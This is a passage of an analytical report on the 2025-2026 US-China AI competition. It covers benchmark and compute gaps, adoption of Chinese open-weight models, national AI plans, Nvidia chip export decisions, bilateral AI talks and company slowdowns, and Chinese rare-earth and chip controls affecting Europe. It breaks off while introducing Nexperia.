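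DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. The scores below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which covers a newer model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai.

| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths competition (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 100% | 99% | 97% |
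| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 75% | 74% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | Yes | 71% | 39% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 42% | 44% |

All three models score close to full marks in maths, so that test can no longer distinguish them. PortBench is secret, so no developer could have tuned a model to it. But tuning cannot explain the whole pattern, because the hacking test is public and the gap there is almost as wide.

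The centre judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Zhipu had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI is not neutral, because its tasks include advancing American leadership in AI and it belongs to the department that administers the export controls. But it chose its tests before it knew the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

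A lag measured in months also leaves out price. The centre compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on the tasks that both could solve. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. That advantage is modest, but Chinese models look cheapest when compared with the most expensive American ones. According to Dubach (2026), in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, R1 matched a leading American model at about one twenty-seventh of the running cost.

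Unreleased models make the gap harder to measure. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The centre had access to the model, which scored 57 per cent on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. Comparing only publicly available models would have underestimated the American lead, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

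Hacking is also where the gap has recently closed fastest. In July 2026 British and American government testers set Moonshot's new Kimi K3 a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which cites this finding, concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Five months had passed since Anthropic held Mythos Preview back, so the lag had barely changed, but anyone could now download a model with similar hacking ability.

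### Why the gap looks smaller in percentages

News reports usually give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, put it at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). By October, the state newspaper China Daily was reporting a gap of about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

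The 2025 edition of Stanford's index took its comparison from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If the 2026 figure has the same basis and the leader's rating is about 1,500, a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and the leader would win about 56 of every 100 votes between the two models. Most people would hardly notice such a difference in everyday conversation, but the gap may be larger on harder tasks that they seldom give a chatbot, such as rewriting a whole program.

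The percentage gap means little, because the zero point of these ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the predicted votes unchanged but cut the gap from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent. The American government's scores of 800 and 1,260 are on a similar scale, where the gap would be 37 per cent. Estimates in months avoid this problem.

| Estimate | Date | How far behind |
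|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023 | December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models since January | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 6 months |

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi put Moonshot's model at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. Most estimates for 2026 fall between four and eight months. It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in January that it might not have narrowed. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen it to nine months.

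Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A company that relies on copying can stay close behind the leader but will find it hard to overtake. If distillation explains much of China's progress, the lag should grow as American companies get better at preventing distillation.

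### The gap in compute

The difference in compute is much larger, but its size depends on the unit. Analysts often count chips as equivalents of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. China has about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute by this measure and about 11.5 per cent by the electricity its AI chips can draw, according to Europe 2031, which takes both figures from Epoch AI.

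Both can be true because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026, and 11.5 per cent of that is 3.45 gigawatts. Suppose that China's chips do 40 per cent as much computing per gigawatt as everyone else's:

| | Power | Computing per gigawatt | Total computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3.45 GW | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Rest of the world | 26.55 GW | 1 | 26.55 |
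| China's share | 11.5% | | 5% |

The H100 count is a better guide than gigawatts to which models a country can train and how many people can use them, though gigawatts are useful for planning power stations and grids.

China has a larger share on a third measure, the performance of known clusters of AI chips, according to figures quoted by Dubach. For the first two measures, the American column below is what remains after subtracting China and Europe. It includes every other country, so it is an upper limit on the American share.

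| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents (published June 2026) | at most 90% | 5% | about 5% |
| Gigawatts (published June 2026) | at most 83% | 11.5% | about 5% |
| Known clusters (published mid-2026) | 74.5% | 14.1% | 4.8% (EU only) |

Europe's share has fallen since early 2025, when it was 6 to 7 per cent. The European figure is based on where data centres are located, so it includes those of American companies. The Chinese figure is based on who owns the chips and excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

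The United States thus has between five and twenty times as much compute as China, if Liang's figure marks the upper end. With so large a gap, it is surprising that Chinese models lag by only four to eight months. Efficient training and distillation help explain the short lag, and so does the way companies use their chips. American developers need much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments, neither of which directly raises the score of their best model.

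### Who uses Chinese models

A country can trail at the frontier and still supply the models most developers build on. Chinese models accounted for 44 per cent of downloads of popular new open models in 2025, against 28 per cent for American ones, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, said that autumn that his company preferred Alibaba's Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap" (The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025)).

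On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, on homeland security and on China, published an investigation of such companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what they found:

- Airbnb uses adapted versions of Qwen on computers in the United States. They handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise 250,000 support cases and calls.
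- Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an outside developer recognised it.
- The delivery company DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to significant use.

The chairmen compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions to remove. They think models could be a worse problem, since companies can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison. The company told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost at once.

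Adoption also gives China less leverage than the comparison suggests, because a downloaded model keeps working whatever Beijing decides, while an ASML machine needs constant servicing. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer. China could still withhold future versions, and a model that nobody updates soon falls behind. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and notes that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

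China may gain more from adoption at home. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that deploying open models takes less compute, so Chinese factories can use them widely and collect industrial data without the best chips. Controls on training chips would do little to stop that.

Usage figures can exaggerate the Chinese lead. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers choose among many AI models. In one week of October 2026, Chinese models processed 87 trillion tokens (pieces of text) there and American models processed 19 trillion, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. But these figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter attracts people who care about price because it makes switching easy.

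In November, the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The chairmen want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight alternatives (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

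### Are there two leaders?

The first of the five tests for calling this a race is whether two leaders are close together and well ahead of everyone else. The United States and China roughly pass this test in released models, but in compute the United States leads alone. Counted in H100s, China has about as much compute as Europe, although American companies own part of the compute in Europe.

Comparing countries also hides how close the companies are. The table converts the gaps between Epoch AI's scores from the end of 2025 to months, at 14 points a year.

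| Company and model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 3.5 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 147.4 | 5.6 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | 7.5 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 | 8.0 |

Grok 4 was closer to the three Chinese models than to Gemini 3 Pro, though it was several months older than most of the others. OpenAI had more reason to worry about losing the lead to Google than to any company in China. The national labels are also imprecise, since Epoch AI lists the models of London-based Google DeepMind as both American and British.

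No independent company outside the two countries is in this group. The closest European company is Mistral, in Paris. Its Medium 3 model scored 135 in May 2025, when the best Chinese model had 139 and the best American one 147. Chinese developers soon widened their lead over Mistral, and Alibaba had a model at 145 by July.

Mistral does better among open-weight models. Late in 2025 it had the only one from outside China in the top 25 on Chatbot Arena, ahead of every open American model (The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*). Other countries had very small shares of open-weight downloads that year, with British and German developers each below 3 per cent.

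## What the two governments and their companies have been aiming at, 2025–2026

In the summer of 2025, the American and Chinese governments published national AI plans within five weeks of each other, and only the American one describes a race. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares this to the space race. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or the AI Plus plan, mentions no rival and sets targets for how widely China should use AI.

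### The two plans

| | United States, July 2025 | China, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The most powerful in the world | Stronger basic models, by several technical routes |
| Use | A "try-first" culture in industry | Over 70% uptake of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, over 90% by 2030 |
| Chips | More production at home, none of the best for adversaries | Breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters |
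| Open models | Leading ones "founded on American values" | An open-source community with international influence |
| Other countries | Sell allies the whole range of American AI technology | Help poorer countries build up their own AI |

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It is unclear whether the Chinese targets count people, companies or devices.

The White House described a race but set no finish line such as AGI. It predicted that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. On that view, the country with the most users and products wins, even if it isn't the first to make a discovery. The White House also thought the main bottleneck might be slow adoption by large organisations, for example in health care, rather than a shortage of good models.

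The two governments therefore have much the same aims for using AI. They differ about frontier models, because the State Council did not ask for the best in the world. They also differ about allies. The White House wanted friendly countries to copy American export controls and not sell China anything that American companies are barred from selling it. It proposed using the foreign direct product rule and tariffs against countries that made such sales.

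Later American texts still described AI as a contest. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. In a December order against state AI laws, he described the country as in a race with adversaries for supremacy. In 2026 he began to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. American officials who now mention superintelligence may mean AI of any kind, so their use of the word is weak evidence that Washington is aiming for AI far beyond human ability.

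### Does Beijing want the most capable AI first?

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026, gives some support to both answers. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter aisafetychina, reviews all 30 mentions of AI and finds that the plan is organised around productive use. The previous plan had treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also concludes that Beijing is prioritising broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the world's 28 best language models.

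But the plan also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". The AI Plus plan had not gone that far, as the South China Morning Post noted. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The phrase gives no date, and the Chinese term can also mean "general AI" more loosely. The government also promised "extraordinary measures" to make China a global leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

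President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and must always stay under human control. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years and welcomed a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai. He was addressing foreign guests, and the message suited a country that wants them to use its technology. Xi also valued China's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more. The 2017 plan had set a target of about 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry in 2030, though the two categories may not match.

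Some Chinese companies state much bolder aims than their government. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. Robin Li of Baidu, by contrast, has said that models are worthless without applications.

Alibaba's budget is modest compared with Wu's ambition. The company had promised 380 billion yuan, about 53 billion dollars, for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Amazon invested more than twice as much in 2025 alone, though that figure includes warehouses. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent at most. He said serving customers used up most of his company's compute, while American companies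 could devote much of theirs to next-generation research.

Lin's complaint makes the official documents harder to interpret. A government so short of compute has good reason to stress wide use, so its plan would look much the same whether it came from preference or necessity. The Trump administration has twice offered China more compute, and Beijing's reactions are one way to tell which it is.

### The sale of Nvidia's chips to China

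Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with the American rules of October 2023. The H200, designed for the world market, has more than six times the H20's processing power. The last column of the table shows how well each decision fits a race to build the most capable model.

| Date | Decision | Fits such a race? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | Yes |
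| July–August 2025 | Washington lets sales resume, and Nvidia agrees to hand over 15% of the revenue | No |
| July–September 2025 | China's internet regulator questions Nvidia about security, and officials discourage purchases | No |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Washington allows H200 sales case by case and takes 25% | No |
| January 2026 | Chinese customs reportedly turn H200s away, then Beijing reportedly approves some purchases | Partly |
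| December 2026 | Congress prepares to ban sales of Blackwell chips for 18 months | Yes |

The Trump administration wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". If Chinese companies kept writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei would lose customers, which fits the White House's interest in having the largest ecosystem. This goal differs from racing to build the best AI model, because a country in that race would hardly sell its rival the chips it most lacks. In the race model from 2013, such sales would also make a disaster more likely, because the leader would have less of a lead to give up for the sake of safety.

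Beijing's response suggests that it accepted weaker AI in the short run to get a stronger chip industry later. To get the most capable AI as soon as possible, it should have let companies buy every H20 they could. Nvidia sold 4.6 billion dollars' worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. In the quarter that ended in October, with sales legal again, it sold about 50 million dollars' worth, and it blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition. USCC (2026), a bulletin from the US-China commission that advises Congress, describes how China's leadership has pressed AI developers to use domestic hardware.

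This is limited evidence, because the H20 was a poor chip for training large models and Chinese companies could rent better ones in data centres abroad. When Washington offered the much better H200, Beijing reportedly let a few large companies buy it. Beijing may have been refusing the chips China could replace and accepting some of those it could not. That would be a sensible policy for a government that wants both capable AI and independence but is not in a great hurry to get capable AI.

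Congress has been stricter than the president. The text of the annual defence bill, which a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026, contains three measures on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, another measure would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, said the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The licence requirement would restrict the renting of chips abroad.

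A ban that began in December 2026 would last until about mid-2028, more than three years after Blackwell chips went on the market. The H200 is one generation older, and Washington still allows it into China case by case (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Even the strictest proposal might therefore let China buy better chips than Huawei's.

Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Beijing denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains, although it had discouraged purchases from Nvidia (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The measures gained support after a scandal about contacts between Nvidia and a former executive of another company, whom American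 officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies this. Domestic politics and fear of Chinese AI thus both helped decide the timing of the measures.

### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the best-known early objection to talk of an AI race, returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He accepts that the two countries compete in AI but disputes the claim that China is racing the United States to AGI or superintelligence, with lasting dominance for the winner. He finds little evidence that China is in such a race, and he repeats his earlier warning that belief in a race can create one.

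Most of what Beijing has done since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote supports him, including the AI Plus plan and the response to the H20. China could be hiding its real programme, as it hid its EUV prototype, but an attempt at AGI would be harder to hide because it would take a large part of the compute that China's known developers are already short of. Beijing could also have no such project now but be able to start one quickly, since the engineers and data centres used for other AI work could be used for AGI too. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is about current intentions, which can change faster than export controls can take effect.

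The case for calling this a race is stronger if it does not depend on Beijing wanting AGI. AI that finds and exploits software flaws is useful to any intelligence service, and a state that falls behind may be unable to protect its networks, so each government has a reason to keep up with the other, even if both would rather spend the money elsewhere. The leading companies in both countries are also trying to build AGI, with their governments' support. If one of them succeeds, the State Council's earlier requests for practical applications, such as smart farm machinery, will matter little.

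This argument gives both sides good reason to avoid being far behind, but it doesn't show that either needs to be first. To protect its networks, a country needs good defences and enough time to install them, and it might have both with AI that is some months behind the best.

The second of the five tests for calling this a race is whether the two leaders seek the same thing. Their governments' goals only partly overlap. Both want AI widely used at home and their technology adopted abroad, but only Washington has made having the most powerful systems an explicit goal. The aims of OpenAI and DeepSeek are much closer to each other than those in the two governments' plans.

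### The talks of 2026

The two governments held several rounds of talks in 2026 that could slow either of them down, which one might not expect in an all-out race. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, which China's foreign ministry confirmed (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would be about keeping the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. He also called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

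At a second summit, in Washington in September, the two governments agreed on regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but not on a name for the talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said what kind of incident would be serious enough to report. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

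Neither side agreed to slow down. Asked about regulating advanced AI, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Before a third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, while they went on competing (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

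Each side took the other's willingness to talk as a sign of its own strength. Bessent said Beijing was interested in talks because the United States was ahead. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

The two countries can hold these talks and still be in a race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for two more decades. An incident channel lowers the risk of a misunderstanding but doesn't change how fast either side builds. A commitment that slows one side down would be stronger evidence against a race, and in 2026 companies made such commitments.

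### Pauses, and who speeds up because of whom

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model reliably do what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse.

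Anthropic's six-week training delay hardly changes the American lead over China, though it looks like a large sacrifice for a company that believes the race is close. Six weeks is between a sixth and a third of the four to eight months by which Chinese models trail, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Smaller experiments at Anthropic continue, and other American companies can move ahead in the meantime, so Anthropic risks losing ground mostly to OpenAI and Google.

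The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web, they suggested measuring this gap by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options.

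Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A developer can also improve a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks, without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan therefore expected a limit on perplexity to push companies to use more reinforcement learning. If a limit stopped American developers altogether and Chinese developers ignored it, the Chinese could catch up in four to eight months at their present pace. The proposal therefore needs either Chinese participation or limits that rarely delay developers for longer than that.

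Both announcements show that the leading companies think they have some room to slow down. The fourth test is whether one side moves faster because of the other. The clearest example involving China came a week after DeepSeek released R1, when Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini a few days later, but had already planned to. The longer-lasting response came in August 2025, when OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Altman had earlier admitted that the company might have been wrong to keep its models closed.

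Domestic rivals have provoked faster responses. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because of Google's Gemini 3. He put off other projects to improve ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. In China, Alibaba released a new model on the first day of the 2025 Lunar New Year holiday, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, and many observers saw DeepSeek as the reason.

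The two governments respond to each other more clearly, though mostly over chips. American export controls led Beijing to spend more on a domestic chip industry, and Congress now wants to restrict the equipment that this industry buys. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators expect further controls to have the same effect as earlier ones. This cycle slows each side in some areas and speeds it up in others, unlike a race in which both simply go faster.

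American regulation is the best example of a government decision that might speed up AI itself. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because the US needed to preserve its lead, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. But he had also promised deregulation in many industries where China was not the issue, and AI companies had lobbied for it, so it is hard to say what he would have done about AI without a Chinese rival. Chip policy meets the fourth test, and perhaps regulation does too, but there is little sign that the pace at which companies build models does.

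### What is being first worth?

The third test is whether being first brings a lasting advantage. In the space race, to which the White House compares the AI race, the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961. Neither gave it a lasting lead, and Americans remember winning the race.

In AI, too, leads have been short so far, and customers can often switch models quickly, as DoorDash could for most of its uses of Chinese AI. If the main benefits come from wide use, as both governments' plans suggest, a country that gets a model six months late but uses it everywhere could gain more than the country that invented it.

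People who expect a lasting advantage usually answer that AI will soon do most AI research. The leader's AI would then build a better AI, which would build a still better one. If a follower takes exactly the same path six months behind the leader, the delay stays at six months, but the gap in ability widens as progress speeds up. The table starts from Epoch AI's pace of 14 points a year.

| Pace of progress | Gap after a six-month delay | Equivalent at the old pace |
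|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 7 points | 6 months |
| Twice as fast | 14 points | 1 year |
| Ten times as fast | 70 points | 5 years |

About seven points separated Gemini 3 Pro from Grok 4 at the end of 2025, and few people would call that gap decisive. A lead equal to five years of progress might let a country break into a rival's networks at will or defeat its weapons.

Even so, the advantage would last only if the leader used it to stop the follower, or if progress did not level off before the follower caught up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. This precedent may be a poor guide to AI that can help design better AI, since nuclear weapons could not help design better weapons.

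The assumption that the follower takes the same path six months behind is also doubtful. Copying could shorten China's lag, but its shortage of compute could make the lag much longer, since automated researchers need chips both to run and to do experiments. If two countries had equally good automated researchers, the one with ten times as many chips could run far more of them. Its lead in models would then last as long as its lead in compute, and the number of advanced chips each country could make or buy would matter more than a head start of some months.

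## How China and the United States each cut off supplies to Europe, 2025–2026

Europe makes very few AI chips, so how many it can use depends largely on what American companies are allowed to sell it. In January 2025, in its last full week in office, the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited that number for most EU countries. Over the next year and a half, China held back rare earths and simple chips that European carmakers needed, and the Trump administration cut off access to two of the best AI models.

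### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy AI chips almost without limit. Ten of the allies were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 EU members, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were in a middle group with most of the world. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none.

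Each country in the middle group had a quota to last until the end of 2027. The rule counted chips by multiplying their speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers they work on. The quota was 790 million, and an Nvidia H100 counts as about 15,800, so:

790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Newer chips would have used up the quota faster. Nvidia's B300 does 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which counts as 60,000 (15,000 times 4), so the quota would have allowed about 13,000 of them. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per customer a year would not have counted, and large cloud companies could have applied for permission to build data centres outside the quotas. A Polish start-up could therefore still have rented chips from Microsoft, but a Polish company that wanted its own very large data centre would have needed a share of the quota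 or special approval from Washington.

The European Commission immediately protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The quotas never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule and not enforce it. Its officials complained that the rule treated dozens of countries as second-class and burdened American companies. Nvidia had also lobbied hard against it, so European objections were at most one of several reasons for the decision.

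The rule had also covered model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Washington first tried to control access to finished models the following year.

### China's rare-earth controls

On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. *China's rare-earth export restrictions*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Szczepański, 2025), describes this as a response to American tariffs. But the requirement applied to buyers everywhere, including those in the EU, which gets all its heavy rare earths from China.

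By early June, European makers of car parts had shut several production lines. Their trade association said China had approved only about a quarter of the licence applications. In July, Bloomberg's *EU Wrestles With China’s Chokehold Over Crucial Defense Supplies* (2025) reported that European traders could hardly buy the metals directly from China any more and were scrambling to find them on the secondary market. Defence manufacturers said they could manage with their stocks for the time being.

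Stocks explain why the harm took about two months to appear:

weeks until a factory stops = weeks of stock / (1 − share of normal deliveries that still arrive)

In a hypothetical example, a factory with six weeks' stock of magnets that still gets a quarter of its usual deliveries can run for 6 / 0.75 = 8 weeks. A few licences can therefore keep a factory going without removing the pressure on it.

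The EU negotiated, and at a summit in July Beijing promised a faster way to deal with urgent cases. On 9 October, Beijing announced much broader controls, which were to cover foreign-made products from 1 December. According to *A blow dealt to Europe's defence* (2025), by the Warsaw think tank OSW, a product made outside China would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. Buyers in the defence industry would generally get no licence.

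The rule resembled the American de minimis rule but had a much lower threshold than the usual 25 per cent. In a product worth 50 million euros, 50,000 euros' worth of Chinese rare earths would have been enough to trigger it. China also planned to decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths for making chips of the 14-nanometre generation and below, or for the equipment to make them, which includes ASML's machines.

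Rare earths go into ASML's lithography machines and inspection tools, but its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that the company's planning and long production cycles could absorb a temporary disruption, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*. He had reason to reassure investors. The German car industry's association was more worried and warned of further shortages in batteries and semiconductors, S&P Global's *China's latest rare earth curbs threaten European auto supply chains* reported.

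The October controls also covered technology for processing rare earths. *How can the EU navigate China's rare earths export controls*, by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, took this as a sign that Beijing wanted to limit Europe's options for reducing its dependence. Before an EU summit that month, officials discussed using the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets the EU respond to economic pressure with its own trade restrictions (China.Table's *Rare earths* (2025)), but they did not use it. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the new controls until November 2026 but kept the April licence requirements.

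Beijing kept using rare earths against individual European companies. In July 2026 the EU sanctioned 14 Chinese companies for allegedly helping Russia get around earlier measures. The next day China barred its exporters from selling 14 European companies any goods with both civilian and military uses, the Italian news agency 9Colonne reported. They included Sindlhauser Materials, a German maker of coatings in ASML's supply chain. The arms maker Rheinmetall and the Czech truck maker Tatra were also on the list, according to S&P Global, so China may well have chosen Sindlhauser without thinking of ASML.

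By October Sindlhauser was at risk of going out of business within months. Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier* reported talks in which the EU would lift the restrictions it had imposed on one Chinese company over Ukraine if China lifted its own on Sindlhauser. The EU was to move first, which required all 27 member states to agree. China had found, perhaps by accident, a weak point in the supply chain of ASML, Europe's best-known chokepoint.

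### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that often cost a few cents each. A modern car contains hundreds of them. The company once belonged to Philips, which also part-owned ASML, but the Chinese group Wingtech has owned it since 2019. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Europe and sends about 70 per cent of the resulting chips to China for packaging.

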